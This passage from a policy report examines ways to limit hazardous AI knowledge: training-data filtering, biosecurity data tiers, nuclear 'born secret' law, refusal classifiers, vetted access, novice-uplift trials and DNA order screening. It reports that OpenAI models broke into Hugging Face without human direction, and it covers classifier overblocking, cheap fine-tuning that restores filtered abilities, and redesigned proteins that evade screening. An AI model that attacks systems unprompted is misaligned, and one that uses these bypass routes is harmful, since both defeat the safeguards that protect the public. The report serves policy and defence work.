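This weakness could be useful for a hosted model, because a developer could train the model without the dangerous facts and then let only vetted users connect it to a database that contains them.

These models were small and not very capable, so it matters whether filtering still works on larger ones. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They compared removing whole documents with removing single tokens, which lets a model learn from the rest of an article that mentions a disease in one sentence. They calculated that the largest model filtered by document used about 30 times as much computing power as an unfiltered model would have needed to predict medical text equally well. For the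 largest model filtered by token, the figure was more than 7,000 times. Both figures grew with the size of the model. Filtering also slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

The researchers also addressed a common worry, that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, the model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, without starting to refuse ordinary questions. The model trained on data with whole medical documents removed did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

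### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking

Moonshot AI tried filtering on a model about 400 times the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed its model getting steadily better at hacking as the later stages of training grew. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training text and security exercises among the reinforcement-learning tasks. Before releasing the weights, it removed both and kept the general programming tasks. The company did not want to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

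Moonshot measured the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model got the program, its source code and a short hint. It then had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
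| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The filtering removed about a sixth of the new model's gain over K3. It also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but that would not deter an attacker who can try another target. Maier praised Moonshot for publishing the comparison and called the effect "more modest than the framing suggests". An attacker who wanted the missing ability could also download DeepSeek's model.

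K3's low score may have been an accidental result of its training data. The Decoder, a technology news site, discussed the possibility that Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's answers and that these contained little about cyberattacks, though nobody has proved this. If so, a laboratory whose model refuses dangerous requests also filters the training data of anyone who trains on that model's answers. The benefit was brief, since K3.1 Pro far surpassed K3 within about three months.

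### Facts and skills

The two experiments suggest that filtering removes specialised facts better than it removes skills. A fact about a particular virus appears in a small number of documents, most of which use words that a filter can look for. But hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming ability, which a model can learn from millions of documents that never mention an attack. Someone who understands a program well enough to repair it can often see how to break it. Moonshot's test also supplied the source code and a hint, so it resembled the test in which O'Brien and colleagues let their models see the abstract.

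The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when developers remove a broad domain of knowledge than when they target a narrower behaviour. An earlier update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), said that filtering may be fairly good at preventing help with weapons but not at preventing offensive language. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a model needs precise information to help with a weapon but can produce offensive language without it. Filters therefore seem to work best on a whole subject with its own vocabulary, such as the virology of dangerous pathogens.

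The comparison is imperfect, though. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, which had presumably already been trained on a good deal of text about computer security, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* were never trained on most of the biology. More thorough filtering might have reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking score further, but it might also have made the model worse at writing secure programs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely intertwined as hacking and cyber defence. It also raises the question of whether models can acquire dangerous abilities from harmless data, in which case no filter would be enough.

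### Security tiers for biological data

Developers have already left virus data out of two biological design models, Evo 2 and ESM3, which made both worse at tasks involving viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues want to go further and control the most dangerous data before any developer gets them. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs):

| Level | Data covered | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
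| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority | Open |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed, with access logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Only for people with verified identities |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, escape immunity or resist treatment | Approval for each use |
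| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the natural ones | Screening of users in advance |

At the top two levels, the data would stay inside a "trusted research environment", a locked-down computer system. Researchers would send in programs to run on the data and receive only results that had passed a check. England's OpenSAFELY service already does this with health records. A system for pathogen data could also stop researchers from taking away the weights of a model they had trained there. Its operators might plant fake records, such as a protein that could never fold, to catch anyone browsing data they had no reason to view.

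Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, and pay public or private bodies to build the secure systems. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, and a committee would review each classification by a fixed deadline. The rules would apply only to newly created data, and would cover private companies as well as scientists with government grants.

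The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast episode with a co-author of the proposal, estimated that the proposal would restrict about one per cent of biological data. The share of researchers affected could be quite different. Most biologists would notice no change, but someone who studies how coronaviruses escape immunity might need permission for much of their work.

The idea has a fair amount of support among scientists, though perhaps less than press coverage implied. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. According to *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), the researchers endorsed a more general appeal against misuse after a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA.

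### Objections to the tiers

The most serious doubt is whether models need the restricted data to learn what makes a virus dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that they need laboratory measurements, because a genome alone reveals too little about how an infection will go. But some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive, and many sequences are public. The researchers acknowledge that they will have to revise the framework if larger models can learn enough this way. They call the framework a set of hypotheses and ask for experiments that train models with and without each type of data.

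Controls could also slow the response to a new disease. In the blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia author who otherwise admires the proposal asked how it would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. This answers much of the objection, but somebody would first have to recognise the outbreak. Vaccine developers also rely on earlier work on related viruses, and they might have had to request access to it in advance.

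Scientists have reason to expect delays. The NIH's committees for genetic data can take months to answer a request, and some researchers have found their decisions arbitrary and almost impossible to appeal. The proposal therefore includes deadlines and a right of appeal. It would also be expensive, because a secure system for training AI models needs many advanced chips as well as data safeguards.

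American policy is also moving towards more sharing. The White House's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI on very large scientific datasets. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, complained that American biological data were already stuck in separate institutions and incompatible formats, slowing research and weakening national security. He proposed managed access as a remedy, so sharing and restriction may be compatible. A common system could give approved researchers data they cannot get today. But *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), which summarizes a National Academies report, notes that good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Losing access to any of them would therefore hinder scientists' work.

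### How text and biological data meet the eight conditions

The same scarcity makes biological measurements easier to restrict. To find out how mutations change a viral protein, researchers may have to make thousands of versions of the protein and test each one. This takes a laboratory, biological samples, trained staff and money. Nobody can scrape the results from the web before the laboratory publishes them, and a language model cannot reliably generate them.

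| Condition | General text | New measurements of dangerous pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | No | Partly: producing them takes a laboratory, but the result is a file |
| Few holders | No | Yes, until publication |
| Recognisability | Partly: filters find specialised facts better than material that teaches a skill | Mostly: scientists know what they measured, but nobody has tested the tiers |
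| No other source | No | Partly: foreign laboratories can repeat the work, and sequences may be enough |
| Skill barrier | Low for fine-tuning an existing model | Higher: users need some biology too |
| Limited civilian demand | No | Mostly, though vaccine researchers need them |
| Acceptance | Low | Mixed: many scientists support controls, but some fear delays |
| Leak tolerance | None: the text is already public | Low for each dataset, but a leak does not expose the others |

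A laboratory's unpublished measurements are most like a company's closed weights, except that scientists normally want to publish their data. The scientists enforcing a data restriction would therefore have to go against their own habit of publishing, and the first drafts of the rules would depend on them to classify their own experiments correctly.

Bloomfield and colleagues admit that their system can work in the long run only if every country with major biological research adopts similar rules, because open data cross borders freely. They think countries could agree, since none benefits when dangerous capabilities spread. Until then, American controls would hardly hinder a state that can run the same experiments. The controls would do more to hinder a small group that could train a model but has no laboratory to produce the data.

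Restricting access to biological data would also make filtering last longer. A developer can leave virus data out of an open-weight model's training set, but anyone who has those data can fine-tune the model on them. An attacker can collect filtered-out text from the web, but would have to steal unpublished measurements or repeat the experiments. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore argue that good data controls would make it safer to publish the weights of biological models.

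## Hazardous knowledge obtained from general-purpose models

Filtering training data only helps with facts that a model has not yet learned. Once a model has learned something dangerous, its developer has to limit what users can get out of it. American law already restricts knowledge of nuclear weapon designs through the "born secret" doctrine, now part of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which applies even if the person who worked out a design has never seen a classified document. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the government had last classified privately generated information in 2001.

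### A hydrogen bomb from public sources

The best-known test of the doctrine began in 1978, when *The Progressive*, a left-wing American monthly, commissioned the activist Howard Morland to write about nuclear secrecy. Morland had no security clearance and had taken only five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) describes how Morland interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb. After six months Morland had a fairly accurate account of how the bomb works, and the government asked a federal court to stop the magazine from printing it.

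The government admitted that some of the information was public, but argued that nobody had explained these ideas together before. Judge Robert Warren accepted this in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) and issued a preliminary injunction against the article. He did not think anyone could use it as a do-it-yourself guide, because "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement" without a large, sophisticated industry and a team of talented scientists. But he thought the article might save a medium-sized country from some dead ends, and that even a delay could matter a great deal with such weapons. He considered the damage to free speech if he wrongly blocked the article less serious than the nuclear war he might contribute to if he wrongly allowed it.

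The injunction lasted about six months. During that time, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, put his own reconstruction of the bomb in a letter to a senator. A Wisconsin newspaper printed the letter on 16 September 1979, and the government gave up its case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) on 1 October, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue.

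No higher court ever decided whether the injunction was constitutional. The lawsuit may also have made the leak worse. Scientists at a government laboratory complained that officials had in effect confirmed that Morland's design was right, which readers could not otherwise have known.

### Can a model's answer be born secret?

*AI “Born Secret”?*, a Princeton analysis by Zhang and Henderson, argues that the doctrine may well apply to AI. If a model gives someone instructions for building a nuclear bomb, its developer could be liable for communicating secret data, even if the model assembled them from public sources. The developer of a hosted model can filter its answers, so only the answers might be secret. But anyone can retrieve what an open-weight model has learned, so its weights might be secret from the moment training put the information into them. The law may therefore already forbid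 releasing some models.

The Act punishes people who communicate such data only if they mean to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Warren more or less inferred that the magazine had reason to believe this from the harm the article could do. Zhang and Henderson point out that AI developers regularly warn that their models might help people make nuclear weapons, so they would struggle to claim that they had not considered the possibility.

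This reading is plausible, but it relies heavily on one judge's preliminary decision. The doctrine also fits models awkwardly. Warren had a finished article in which the government could mark the passages it wanted removed, but a model's answer does not exist until somebody asks for it. Officials would have to tell developers which facts to block, and the historian Alex Wellerstein noted in his interview with D'Agostino that officials often cannot explain why something is secret without giving the secret away. The Act also covers only nuclear information, so it gives the government no similar power over answers about pathogens or hacking.

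### Pieces of public knowledge

Much hazardous knowledge is public, but only in pieces. Wellerstein once received two copies of the same government guide, each redacted by a different official, and could sometimes recover the full text by combining them. Morland did something similar on a larger scale. Warren stressed how much skill this took, since Morland had to recognise what was relevant, ask the right questions and make good guesses.

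A language model can do part of that work for people who lack the skill. In its assessment of GPT-4, OpenAI said that a key risk was the model's ability to provide public but hard-to-find information in a form that non-experts can understand (cited in Pan and Cheng, *Unleashing AI for Peace*, 2025). A model can also answer follow-up questions and suggest why an attempt failed, which an article cannot do.

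A court can stop a magazine from publishing hazardous knowledge because the magazine has an editor and a publication date, whereas a model answers one person at a time, in private. The same question may come from a student, a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. Developers of open-weight models cannot monitor users at all, so Pan and Cheng propose taxing developers according to how much their models could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The tax would reward developers who add safeguards or restrict access. Pan and Cheng acknowledge that nobody can yet measure this contribution precisely.

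### Refusals, classifiers and vetting

Refusal training is one of several safeguards that developers of hosted models combine. It adds little to the cost of running a model, but the model can infer a user's intent only from the conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, shows that this training does not improve steadily. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests, but it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It also accepted users' unverifiable claims to be authorised somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

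Classifiers provide a second check. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company built the ones that watch for dangerous biology:

1. Staff write a set of rules describing which content to block and which to allow, with advice from outside experts.
2. They produce training examples that follow the rules.
3. They train a small, fast model on these examples and check that it catches harmful requests and lets harmless ones through.
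4. When the classifier detects a forbidden request or answer, the system sends the request to a weaker model, Opus 5.

The fourth step is less restrictive than a refusal because the user still gets an answer. But Anthropic also treats Opus 5 as capable of helping someone make a known biological or chemical weapon, so passing a request to that model reduces the risk without removing it. Opus 5 has its own safeguards.

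The main difficulty is deciding how much harmless content to block. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from poisonous components of snake venom, and some vaccine researchers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. An attacker can describe their work in the same terms. Anthropic therefore blocked some requests that were probably harmless, as it did for hacking, and in June 2026 it blocked so many that Fable 5 could answer almost no questions about biology.

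The available figures mostly cover requests that the classifiers wrongly blocked. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that under 5 per cent of sessions on average triggered any safeguard. The share was much higher for people with biology questions. An independent tester gave the model 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, apparently before Anthropic narrowed the margin, and the classifiers blocked 43 (36 per cent). They blocked every question on high-school biology but only 73 per cent of those on virology, the subject they were presumably meant to catch. They blocked none on mathematics or philosophy.

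In August Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. Users could now ask about their lab results or study for an exam. Fable 5 still did not answer questions on virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists could not use it for much of their work.

Missed requests are harder to count, because nobody knows every way people might disguise a request. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) reported a figure of over 99 per cent for Anthropic's new cybersecurity classifier. That figure covers only the technique behind the June 2026 safeguard failure, so the share of all dangerous requests that get through could be very different. When Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic had not found any critical way round its safeguards. This is only mildly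 reassuring, because the bypass of Fable 5 came to light only after that model's launch.

Vetted access is meant to give professionals the information that the classifiers block. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a November release in which organisations working in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos 5.2, which blocks less than the public Fable 5.2. Vetting works better than a classifier when the danger of a request depends on who makes it, though someone at an approved laboratory could still have bad intentions.

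Anthropic therefore also monitors what approved users do. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company keeps prompts and answers for 30 days by default. A developer that sees a user's whole history may notice a dangerous project that the user has split into questions that each look harmless. Some customers do not want Anthropic to store their data, so the company is developing automated monitoring that runs on data the customer stores.

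A developer can also sell the results of a dangerous skill without giving customers unrestricted use of it. Anthropic's Claude Security, which runs on Mythos, scans a company's programs for flaws and suggests repairs for its staff to review. Any customer on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use it.

### How much does a model help a novice?

These safeguards are justified only if the answers they block would help someone cause harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 used the internet alone, and the other 77 used the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first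 had four hours of training in how to use language models.

Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers provided no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

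Very few people finished the three central tasks, and the models made no clear difference:

| Result | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Only the last difference in the table was statistically significant. The group with models also successfully grew cells about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and 21 of these steps were completed by more people with models than without. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely.

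The trial makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it does not rule out a moderate one. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success in the central tasks.

Models look much more helpful in written tests. They outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in the experts' own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports on two groups of biology novices. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds worked on programming tasks. Novices with models did about four times as well as those with only the internet.

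Hong and colleagues suggested that the difference arose partly because experts write the test questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and participants with access to the models requested the right materials no more often than those without. They thought manual skills may also be easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more were no better at growing cells, and the group's confidence in the models fell over the weeks.

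Models have become much stronger since that trial. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks, and that it could offer a malicious user capabilities available nowhere else. In the September system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic was somewhat unsure of this, and it disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks.

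These judgements are consistent with the trial, since they concern newer models and, in part, more capable people. Anthropic was most worried that Mythos 5 without safeguards would help well-resourced groups. If novices benefit little because they cannot recognise a wrong answer, a trained biologist with the same model should benefit more. The greatest danger may then come from people with some training, who are also better at making a request look like legitimate research.

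### Control after the answer

Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, so their study did not test whether participants could obtain the materials. A real attacker would have to buy or steal them, and controlling that step may work better than controlling conversations with the model. A synthetic DNA supplier that screens its customers and their orders can stop a buyer whether they learned the method from a hosted model, an open-weight model or a textbook. The supplier also has a specific order to check, while a classifier has to predict what someone will do with an explanation.

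People have made the same argument about nuclear weapons since the 1940s. Wilson recalls that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, wanted controls to focus more on nuclear materials than on documents. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources to show that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium. The government classified his paper. Zhang and Henderson similarly suggest that if ordinary people can use AI models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps worry less about information and more about what happens afterwards.

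Physical controls are only a partial substitute. Biological materials are far more common than plutonium, and many legitimate laboratories already have what they need. Automation could also make manual skill less of a barrier. Hong and colleagues warned that their results do not apply to models connected to tools that automate laboratory work. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on a simulated robotics test, compared with 27.6 per cent for the version released two months earlier, though handling cells in a real laboratory is a different problem.

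### Nuclear, biological and cyber knowledge

The eight conditions give quite different results for the three kinds of knowledge:

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Strong: enriched uranium or plutonium | Partial: materials and a laboratory | None beyond ordinary computers |
| Few holders | Yes, for the details that remain secret | No: much of it is in published research | No: many people and models have it |
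| Recognisability | Fairly good: few other subjects need weapon designs | Poor: medicine uses the same methods | Poor: repairing a flaw starts with finding it |
| No other source | Partly: outsiders have worked out the main ideas | Mostly no, except for some unpublished data | No, except for the newest models' abilities |
| Skill barrier | Very high | High for novices, but perhaps falling | Low: an agent can do the work |
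| Limited civilian demand | Yes, for weapon designs | No: doctors, students and researchers need it | No: defenders and programmers need it |
| Acceptance | Long-standing law, but no ruling on appeal | Mixed: developers cooperate, but biologists lose access | Mixed: defenders object when safeguards block them |
| Leak tolerance | High: a leaked design supplies no uranium | Moderate: an attacker still needs materials and skill | Low until someone repairs the flaw |

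Nuclear knowledge is the easiest to restrict. It is also the least urgent to restrict, because a country with a perfect weapon design still needs fissile material. Developers can block questions about weapon designs with little effect on honest users, but questions about reactors or radiation medicine need more care.

Blocking a model's answers does the most harm in biology. A classifier strict enough to stop a careful attacker will also stop many researchers, and loosening it so researchers can work will let some attackers through. Giving vetted researchers access reduces this problem. Attackers who do get an answer still have to carry out the physical work.

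Cyber knowledge has no comparable second barrier. Somebody has to carry out a biologist's instructions, but a model can write an attack program and, as an agent, run it, correct its mistakes and try again. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face without a human attacker directing them. A user with such an agent needs little more than a target and a way past the safeguards. Models are also improving quickly at this work. On CVE Rediscovery, a test based on publicly catalogued software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6 per cent in November, up from 78.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 in September.

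Defenders need much the same abilities as attackers, so a developer cannot simply block all cybersecurity work. Anthropic lets every user of Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, but its classifiers still block some harmless security work.

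## Biological design models compared with general-purpose language models

A general-purpose model such as Fable 5 serves schoolchildren and programmers as well as biologists, so any block on dangerous biology also affects people who mean no harm. Biological design models do little except biology and have far fewer users, which should make them easier to restrict. However, universities build most of them, and many developers publish their work for anyone to use.

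### What Evo 2 and ESM3 do

Evo 2 comes from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California. It works much like a language model, except that its text is DNA, a chain of four chemical units written as A, C, G and T. Its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion of these letters, according to *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026), and it can take in a million at once.

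Biologists can give Evo 2 the beginning of a DNA sequence and have it write the rest. They can also have it calculate how probable an existing sequence is. This helps them study mutations, because a mutation that sharply lowers a gene's probability often damages the gene. ESM3, from the startup EvolutionaryScale, does similar work on proteins. A user specifies part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and ESM3 fills in the rest.

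Neither model explains its answers the way a chat model does. Evo 2 returns a string of letters or a number, and the user has to know what to ask for, judge the result and test it in a laboratory.

The safeguards of chat models don't transfer well to biological design models. A chat model can refuse a request because the user has described it in words, whereas a request to Evo 2 may contain only a DNA sequence. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that output filters also suit biology badly, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new sequence will do.

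A chat model is dangerous mainly because it helps people with less skill do what experts can already do. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that some biological tools could instead advance the science and make deadlier attacks possible.

### The first working genomes

When the Arc Institute released Evo 2, the genomes the model had designed existed only on a computer. McCarty explains in *AI-Designed Phages* that many people doubted such designs would work because even the simplest genome contains several genes that have to work together, whereas a protein is a single chain.

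In September 2025, King, Driscoll and colleagues reported in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that they had used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. They based the designs on ΦX174, a tiny virus that biologists have studied for decades. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. One of the 16 used a protein from a distantly related virus to package its DNA, so the models had done more than make small changes to a known genome. Doctors might eventually use designed bacteriophages against bacteria that resist antibiotics.

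About 95 per cent of the designs failed, and the researchers could find the working ones only by making and testing them. ΦX174 also has just 11 genes, and Evo 2 does much worse on more complicated organisms. *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* tested Evo 2 on the stretches of human DNA that control how chromosomes fold, and the model could not distinguish them from random controls.

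### Why narrow models look easier to restrict

Restricting a biological design model, such as a tool that predicts viral mutations, would mostly affect specialists, whereas the order against Fable 5 interrupted service to hundreds of millions of people. Many specialists in this field work at universities, hospitals or drug companies, which can confirm who they are and often have safety committees that already review risky experiments.

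Some companies voluntarily limit access to their best tools. Google DeepMind gives only selected researchers access to AlphaProteo, which designs proteins. Steph Guerra, lead author on a RAND study, told Axios that many tools and datasets at drug companies are proprietary and so already restricted. She was more worried about open tools, including those from universities (Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026)).

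Hazardous data are also easier to find in a biological design model's training set than in a language model's. A developer who wants to leave out viruses can use public databases that label each sequence with the organism it came from, instead of searching billions of web pages for suspicious words.

Someone who obtains a dangerous design still has to make it, which takes DNA, equipment and laboratory skill. In a 2025 laboratory trial, most novices could not complete the central tasks, even with help from the best chat models.

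### Cheap to train and mostly open

Biological models are generally smaller than frontier language models and take less computing power to train. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion weights. Evo 2, one of the largest, has 40 billion, about a seventieth as many as Kimi K3. The smallest training runs took about a day on one GPU, and the largest used roughly a hundredth of the computing power needed to train a frontier language model. Epoch AI thought progress depended more on good data than on chips.

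Export controls on chips can therefore do little about these models. Computing-power thresholds are not much more effective. The 2023 US executive order on AI set a lower reporting threshold for biological models than for others, but GovAI considers it an open question whether computing power indicates how dangerous a biological model is. A small model trained on the right measurements may be more useful to an attacker than a large general one.

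Universities produce most of the models in the database, though companies are far more prominent among the 72 that Epoch AI considered notable. Academics have strong reasons to share their code, because other scientists need it to check results and journals and funders often expect it. About 58 per cent of the models come with open code for running them, 46 per cent with their training data and 23 per cent with open weights. Fewer than 4 per cent are available only through an interface that the developer controls.

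Developers also build on one another's work. About a fifth of the models are modified versions of earlier ones, and 58 of them derive from ESM-2, an open protein model that Meta released in 2022 and can no longer withdraw.

### How many tools have safeguards?

Developers of biological tools rarely add safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2025 count, also by Epoch AI, in which 3 per cent of 375 tools had one. The newer figure is 3.2 per cent of 1,196, but this includes frontier language models, 95 per cent of which have safeguards. Without them, the figure is 1.4 per cent, or about 17 models.

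Many tools in the database, such as those that look for drug molecules, may not need a safeguard. Epoch AI used a language model to read most of the papers and then checked each safeguard found by hand, so it may have missed some. It removed the safeguard information from the public database and shares it only with people who have a legitimate interest.

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compiled an index of AI biological tools. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes how the researchers found 1,131 tools from 76 countries, picked 57 of the most advanced and scored each for dangerous abilities, maturity and availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 as "Red", the category of highest concern, and another 15 as "Amber". Eight of the 13 red tools were fully open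 source.

The researchers counted availability as part of the risk, so an open tool was more likely to end up in the red group. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports better evidence of what developers do from the same analysis, which found no correlation between dangerous abilities and openness among the 57 tools. If developers had been holding back their riskier tools, the two should have been negatively correlated. RAND is now building an observatory to keep the index up to date, with the details reserved for trusted governments.

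### What leaving out virus data achieved

Evo 2 and ESM3 are among the few models whose developers excluded training data as a safeguard. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. They kept bacteriophage genomes, so King and colleagues did not have to work around the exclusion. EvolutionaryScale removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data of ESM3's open version. This made that version much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but hardly worse on other proteins.

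Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested how long such a safeguard lasts. Several of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained models with ESM-2's design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

Filtering worked, and worked better on larger models. As the unfiltered models grew, they became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in both viral and non-viral proteins. The filtered models achieved 99 per cent of this improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36 per cent on viral ones.

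The researchers then found that further training could restore almost everything the filtering had removed. This training cost under $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. An earlier study showed that Evo 2 could also regain some of its missing abilities, but nobody knows how good an unfiltered Evo 2 would have been. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, their filtered data and the code for restoring the lost abilities.

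Retraining the filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* was about as cheap, but an attacker can get protein data more easily than suitable text, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. The $80 also buys only a better score on tests about viral proteins, and Maiwald and colleagues stress that nobody can yet estimate the risk of harm from such scores.

In a more encouraging result, they filtered out only some families of viruses, and the models mostly got worse at those families but stayed about as good at the others. A model apparently has to be trained on data about a family to become good at it. Restricting new measurements of the most dangerous viruses, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose with their tiers for biological data, could therefore prevent later models from becoming good at those viruses, which filtering public data cannot do.

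### Checking the user

Because the requests and outputs are so hard to judge, several proposals focus on the user instead. The most developed is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats. The framework makes access stricter as a tool's risk increases, and gives guidance on rating that risk, deciding which users are legitimate and verifying their identity. Managing access also lets a developer see how people use the tool. Feldman and colleagues propose a similar system with three tiers, modelled on banks' checks against money laundering.

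NTI's framework works only if the developer withholds the weights, so it comes too late for tools that are already open, though it could apply to their successors. A university group using it would have to run servers and check applicants for years after a project's funding had ended, while publishing the weights costs almost nothing. NTI's Jaime Yassif therefore wants funders and governments, as well as developers, to help put the framework into practice.

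Managed access suits biological design models better than chat models, because giving access to a few vetted institutions could meet much of the demand. It would still exclude some legitimate users, such as scientists in poorer countries whose employers a foreign developer cannot easily check.

### Screening DNA orders

Most laboratories buy their DNA from suppliers, which make the molecule from a sequence the customer sends and ship it. Suppliers that screen their orders compare each sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is.

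AI can weaken screening because a design model can write a protein that looks unfamiliar but may still work like a dangerous one. Microsoft researchers showed this in *Science* in October 2025. Working entirely on computers, without making any of the proteins, they produced more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 harmful proteins and ran them through four screening programs. Some of the programs missed many of the redesigned versions, a vulnerability that Zakaria also highlights.

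The researchers warned the software's makers and the authorities before publishing, and worked with the makers on a patch. The patched programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The remaining 3 per cent is a real gap, but a redesigned protein may fail in the laboratory, and an attacker could not know which designs would both pass the screening and work.

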